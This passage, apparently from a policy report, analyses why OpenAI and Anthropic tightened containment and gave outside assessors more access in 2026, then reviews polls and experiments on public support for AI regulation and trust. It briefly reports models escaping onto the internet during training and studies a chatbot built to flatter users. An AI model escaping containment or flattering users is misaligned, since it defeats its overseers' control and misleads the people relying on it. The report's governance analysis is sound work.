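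The EU is considering something similar. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise the AI Office on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models. If the office adopts the method, a voluntary arrangement at two companies could influence how the EU supervises all such models.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's relations with METR are also part of a dispute over three dismissals. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

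The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied to it. A company has good reasons to protect some information, such as details that could help someone steal a model. But outside evaluators depend on staff who are willing to explain problems, and employees may say less if they are unsure what could get them fired.

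The dispute also exposes a possible gap in the Code of Practice. Its rule against retaliation protects workers who give information to authorities, and METR is not an authority. The researchers might therefore lack this protection even if their account is correct. OpenAI's November agreement with METR could make such disputes rarer if it clearly defines what staff may discuss.

### What caused the changes

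Another possible cause is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises to the US government that companies signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

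The table compares the main changes with the events that came shortly before them.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Earlier events that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic suspends cyber tests and reviews past runs | OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its first pause | Hugging Face attack; evidence about Astra; start of EU enforcement |
| 16 September | OpenAI announces a framework for faster incident reporting | Commission warning about reporting; RubyGems disclosure |
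| 20 September | OpenAI begins its second pause | A research model's internet access |
| 15 October | Anthropic widens METR's access | EU questions about evaluators; the Accord |
| November | OpenAI publishes containment rules and appoints embedded assessors | All of the above |

The incidents are the best explanation for the pauses and the stricter containment. Anthropic suspended its tests before the Commission had any power to fine it, and OpenAI announced its first pause about a week before the first formal EU requests. The measures also closely match the failures, since models had escaped onto the internet and banning live connections during training was an obvious step for any company that wanted to avoid a repeat.

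EU pressure could still have contributed to OpenAI's decision to stop training. OpenAI knew in August that the Commission could now investigate it, and a company may act early to make a better impression. But if OpenAI had expected a fine, it could have improved its containment without stopping training. The reasons it gave for stopping were the attack and a threshold in its own framework.

Public alarm grew in September after resignations and warnings from former researchers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with rival developers. Euractiv reports that leaders of several laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, then agreed to strengthen their safety work after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination. Public alarm explains this agreement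 better than the AI Act does, because the Act does not require competitors to coordinate. A shortage of computing power may also have made a slowdown less costly, since OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive ChatGPT plan.

The case for EU influence is stronger on incident reporting. In early September the Commission warned developers to take reporting seriously, and OpenAI announced its new framework later that month. But the announcement came five days after independent researchers had revealed the RubyGems incident, so embarrassment could have prompted it instead.

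Wider access for assessors has at least two plausible political causes. The Commission asked about outside evaluators in August, and the Accord called for outside auditors in September. Anthropic's announcement came 16 days after the Accord. Negotiating employee-like access for six people probably takes longer than that, so the talks may well have begun before the Accord, though it may still have sped up the agreement.

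The Accord could matter more for other companies. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code but is among the six companies that agreed to hire an auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety teams, so the Accord's commitment to have one changes little for them. The Accord's effect will depend on what the auditors may examine and whether they can publish a critical report.

Researchers could better separate these influences by studying developers with no known incident. Mistral AI, a French company, signed the EU's Code but is not one of the six companies in the Accord. If Mistral adopts strict containment and embedded assessors after questions from the AI Office, EU pressure will be a likely reason. If only the six companies hire outside auditors, the Accord will be the better explanation.

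## Public attitudes to AI rules and to near-term and long-term risks

Most Europeans and Americans already wanted AI regulated before public alarm about AI agents grew in autumn 2026. There is much less evidence that regulation makes people trust AI more, and no study appears to isolate the effect of a tiered law on public attitudes. The best experiments found that reading about AI catastrophes does not make people less concerned about present harms such as bias.

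### How many people want AI regulated

The latest EU-wide figures come from the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) reports that the interviews took place in February and March 2026. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports that the question on regulation offered a choice between careful regulation and as few restrictions as possible.

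Three American polls followed the resignations and warnings of September: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press poll reported in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

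| Poll | Published in 2026 | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurobarometer (EU) | June | Regulate AI carefully for safety even if developers face some constraints, or restrict it as little as possible even if this means some safety risks? | 80% regulate, 15% restrict little |
| Quinnipiac (US) | 30 September | Require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
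| Associated Press (US) | 8 October | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Navigator (US) | 21 October | More or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |

Wording probably explains part of the difference between 86% and 66%. Safety standards are a specific measure that few people would oppose, while "more regulation" could mean many things. None of the questions mentioned risk tiers or what the rules would cost respondents.

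CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September poll, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% of Americans chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

It is hard to say how much the September warnings changed opinion. Navigator's figure rose by six points from December 2025, but much else happened in those ten months. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. However, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March.

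### What Europeans think of the postponement

There appears to be no published poll on the EU's decision to postpone the high-risk duties. The full Eurobarometer results came out a day after the European Parliament approved the delay, but people had responded months earlier, and the question on regulation did not mention a postponement.

The closest poll concerns a separate proposal to change data protection rules, which Parliament is still negotiating. *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech* (Palstra, 2026) reports a survey in six EU countries for the campaign group People vs Big Tech. Depending on the country, between 73% and 87% of respondents opposed letting companies train AI on personal data without asking first, even if people could opt out later.

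In January 2026, YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2026) asked more than 1,000 adults in each of five EU countries to choose between protecting online safety and privacy and having a good relationship with the United States. Most respondents in every country chose protection, from 60% in Poland to 73% in France. Those respondents might well have disliked the postponement too, but they might also have accepted it if they had heard that the technical standards were late.

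Many people may never have heard of the law. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* describes an earlier survey of 1,001 Germans for the TÜV Association, which represents testing and certification companies. More people have probably heard of the Act since then, but someone who tells a pollster that AI needs careful regulation is rarely giving an opinion on the Act's tiers.

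### Whether people rank AI uses as the Act does

In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) tested the Act's risk tiers directly. They wrote one-sentence descriptions of 48 AI systems, ranging from software that summarises books to software that infers students' emotions in class. The Act bans 10 of these systems, treats 26 as high-risk and classes 12 as minimal-risk.

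The researchers analysed answers from 1,413 people in Germany, France, Spain and the United States. Each person saw four AI systems chosen at random, without being told the systems' legal class. They rated the risk each system posed to 13 rights and values, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme), and said whether it should be banned, regulated in some way or left unregulated.

People saw moderate risk in every area, with average ratings from 2.57 for the environment to 3.76 for personal data. The next table shows how much the tiers differed for some of the rights.

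| Risk to | High-risk above minimal-risk | Banned above minimal-risk | Banned above high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Equal treatment | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.20* |
| Safety | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.10* |
| Personal data | 0.16* | 0.35 | 0.19* |
| Intellectual property | −0.03* | 0.13* | 0.17* |

\* Could be due to chance.

People's ratings put the systems in mostly the same order as the Act does, but the gaps were small, and the difference between banned and minimal-risk systems was always less than one point on the scale. Most people wanted every system regulated, including the minimal-risk ones, and few wanted bans. For some of the systems the Act prohibits, about one in four people supported a ban. The answers were similar in all four countries.

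Lima and colleagues also asked how important ten of the Act's requirements were. On the same scale from 0 to 6, the average ratings ranged from 4.05 for human oversight to 4.58 for accuracy, robustness and safety. The system's legal class made almost no difference to the ratings.

The researchers conclude that people might prefer a basic set of duties for all AI over the Act's tiers. EU data protection law works roughly this way, since it applies to all processing of personal data and imposes stricter requirements where the risk is greater. The results of a 2020 public consultation are consistent with the researchers' conclusion, as only 39% of the citizens who replied wanted to limit compulsory requirements to high-risk AI, compared with 55% of businesses. But only 406 citizens took part, and they were self-selected.

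The study is weaker evidence against the tiers than it first appears. Respondents gave up nothing by choosing "regulated in some way", which could mean anything from a label to a licence. A person who chose it for an email assistant may only have wanted privacy law to apply, which it already does. The descriptions were also short and neutral. The Act bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities where this causes significant harm, but the researchers left out the harm because mentioning it would have pushed people towards a ban. They acknowledge that this may have reduced support for prohibitions.

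People may also distinguish more sharply between uses of AI when they know more about them. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) cites research in which people saw AI that decides legal cases as high in risk and low in benefit to society. The Act also classifies AI that helps judges apply the law as high-risk.

If the public sees little difference between the tiers, a company gains less from being in a low tier than its lawyers might think. The maker of a minimal-risk product has no legal duty to test it, but customers may expect testing anyway.

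### Whether rules make people trust AI

In a British survey reported by DIGIT, 72% of respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022/23. However, they were predicting their own reaction, and this prediction can't be checked in Britain because it has no general AI law.

Leidorf-Tidå and König plausibly argue in *Designing for trust* that most citizens have neither the expertise nor the information to judge an AI system, so they depend on regulators to do it. If so, a law will probably reassure people only as far as they trust its enforcers. In the German survey, 68% had little or no confidence that government policy would limit AI's risks.

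Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which they told people a system's legal tier and then measured their trust. The closest experiments use labels and certificates, and their results are mixed.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them to judge three scenarios involving AI in cars. Using the word "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" did not significantly change their judgements of the scenarios, but it did make the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent. A label could therefore improve a product's image without affecting what people think it should do in a particular situation.

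*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reviews two experiments on trust labels for AI. One found that the labels increased trust, and the other found no effect. The paper also describes research on seals for online shops, in which the same lead researcher found no effect at first but a strong one years later. Shoppers may have needed time to learn what the seals meant, and the same could be true of AI labels.

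Labels may also raise trust only in products that people doubt. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of software that gives investment advice, describes earlier research on a "trust tipping point", a level of trustworthiness above which a label no longer raises trust.

In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho report an experiment using descriptions of invented AI companies. Clear explanations and openness to public feedback increased trust most, and following national or international standards also helped. The effect of standards is the best sign that regulation could raise trust, although following a standard is not the same as being subject to a law.

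Warnings can lower trust without changing behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot designed to flatter its users. Some people saw no label, and the others saw one of three:

- The first label disclosed only that the system was AI. It had no detectable effect.
- The second disclosed that the system was sycophantic. It lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11.
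- The third described the possible impact on users. It lowered the same two kinds of trust by 0.16 and 0.11.

The effects were small, and even the stronger warnings did little to make people resist the chatbot's advice. The first label resembles the notice that the AI Act requires when people are dealing with a chatbot. Requiring it may still be worthwhile, since people have an interest in knowing, but this experiment gives little reason to expect the notice to change how they use the product.

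Surveys over time cannot isolate the AI Act's effect on public attitudes. HTN reports that 51% of Europeans thought their digital rights were well protected in early 2026, up from 44% a year before. The Act's bans and its first duties for AI models had begun by then, but so had other EU digital laws, and enforcement of the Act was still months away.

More trust would not always be an improvement. Under the Act, the maker of a hiring tool usually certifies its own product. If applicants trusted the tool more because of a declaration that had not been independently checked, they might be less likely to challenge a wrong decision. Americans seem wary of self-certification. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Navigator Research found that people most trusted experts independent of both government and industry to regulate AI.

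### Whether fear of catastrophe distracts from present harms

In 2023, an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. The reasoning is that attention is limited and dramatic stories attract most of it, so voters and legislators preoccupied with human extinction will give less attention to harms such as biased credit scores. Companies might welcome a focus on distant catastrophe, because rules about it interfere less with the products they sell today.

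*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial and asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and argues that people who worry about one AI risk usually worry about others too. Someone who learns that developers cannot fully control their models has reason to worry about both a hiring tool and a future superintelligence.

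Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the two views in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe for humanity, described its present harms, or described its benefits. Participants then rated how concerned they were about various risks.

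Headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more concerned about those risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. This is evidence against the idea that attention to one risk displaces attention to another. In every group, people worried more about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than about catastrophic risks. In a statement from the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, Gilardi said the public debate should not be "either-or".

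The experiments are large and the result is clear, but participants only read a few headlines in a survey. People who follow months of news about rogue AI might react differently. The ratings also let participants report high concern about every risk, so the experiments did not test which risk people would prioritize when their time is limited, such as when choosing what to write to a politician about.

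No direct replication appears to have been published, but related evidence is consistent with the original finding. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports how American voters and AI experts rated 18 scenarios. Both groups considered existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, less likely than economic or ethical harms but more damaging if they happened. People who judge likelihood and severity separately can take an unlikely catastrophe seriously without thinking that common harms matter less.

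In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, but that concern rises when messages are about near-term harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers work for organisations that try to influence public debate on AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages are effective.

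Autumn 2026 was a harder test because the warnings were prominent and followed real incidents. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Alarm about rogue agents had evidently not displaced concern about jobs, although only a comparison with answers to the same questions from before September could show whether either concern had changed.

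Some polls ask respondents to choose which of two concerns worries them more. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Those who chose the first may also have been concerned about agents. The question also doesn't separate near-term from long-term risks, since a person could use AI to cause a catastrophe.

The argument about distraction is stronger for institutions than for individuals, because legislatures have limited time and regulators have a fixed number of staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not show what happens to political agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It cites researchers who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

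The EU's recent decisions are ambiguous evidence about whether attention to long-term AI risks crowds out attention to near-term ones. The EU kept the dates for its rules on the most capable models but delayed its rules on hiring and credit software by 16 months. However, it blamed the delay on late standards, and the law that postponed those duties also banned nudification apps, a response to an existing harm. Showing that long-term risks had crowded out near-term ones would take evidence from inside the institutions, such as staff moving from work on hiring software to work on advanced models.

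A tiered law might also draw people's attention to the risks it names, but nobody seems to have tested this on the public. Cuéllar and colleagues found that managers became more concerned about safety after reading about AI rules, but the public may react differently because they would not have to comply with them.

### Whether the law or the concern comes first

Public concern also produces regulation. The outcry over Grok's sexual images came before the EU's ban on nudification, so a survey taken after the ban would find high concern that the ban did not cause. More generally, countries where people worry about AI may be more likely to pass AI laws, so laws and attitudes would be correlated even if the laws had no effect on attitudes.

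Most survey research cannot separate the effect of AI rules on public attitudes from the effect of attitudes on support for rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to predict support for slowing or banning AI from people's trust and perceived risk. *Understanding support for AI regulation* models a 2023 German survey and includes whether people had heard of the EU's planned rules. Both studies measured everything at one time, so if Germans who knew about the rules were also more worried, the survey could not show whether the news had worried them or worried people had followed the news more closely.

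*Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries by the polling company Mandate. About half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. The continental countries have the AI Act, but this difference in attitudes doesn't establish that the law reassures people.

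Dessewffy offers other explanations. Americans are much more likely to object to a data centre nearby, and he argues that job losses blamed on AI have not yet begun in Europe. Many Europeans are also undecided, with 41% to 45% in five of the countries giving neutral answers or none. The Act is unlikely to have reassured people who had never heard of it. When Lima and colleagues asked about particular systems, Germans, French, Spaniards and Americans gave similar answers.

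Demand for regulation has risen in Britain and the United States, which have no general AI law, so a similar rise in the EU would not be evidence that the Act caused it.

A survey experiment could isolate the effect of a tier. Researchers would describe the same CV-ranking tool to everyone, in an invented country so that they did not have to misstate real law, and randomly vary what people read about its safeguards:

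| Group | What people read | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about safeguards | The starting point |
| 2 | The maker tests for bias voluntarily | Effect of testing (against group 1) |
| 3 | The tool is legally high-risk, and the law requires the same tests | Effect of the law itself (against group 2) |
| 4 | The tool is legally minimal-risk, and the maker does the same tests voluntarily | Effect of the tier (against group 2) |

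Participants would rate their trust in the tool and their concern about several risks, from biased hiring to loss of control. Because stated trust may not match behaviour, they would also choose whether the tool or a person should assess a short application that carries a small prize. The researchers should repeat the questions a month later. They would need roughly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, about the size of the effects in the warning-label experiment.

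Such an experiment would show how people react when they know a tool's tier, but most people will never know it. A second study could repeatedly survey the same people in the EU and Britain from early 2027 until after the high-risk duties begin that December. It would ask about hiring software, which the duties cover, and about software that sets shop prices, which they do not. If people in the EU changed their view of hiring software but not of pricing software, and British views of both stayed the same, the law would be the most likely cause.
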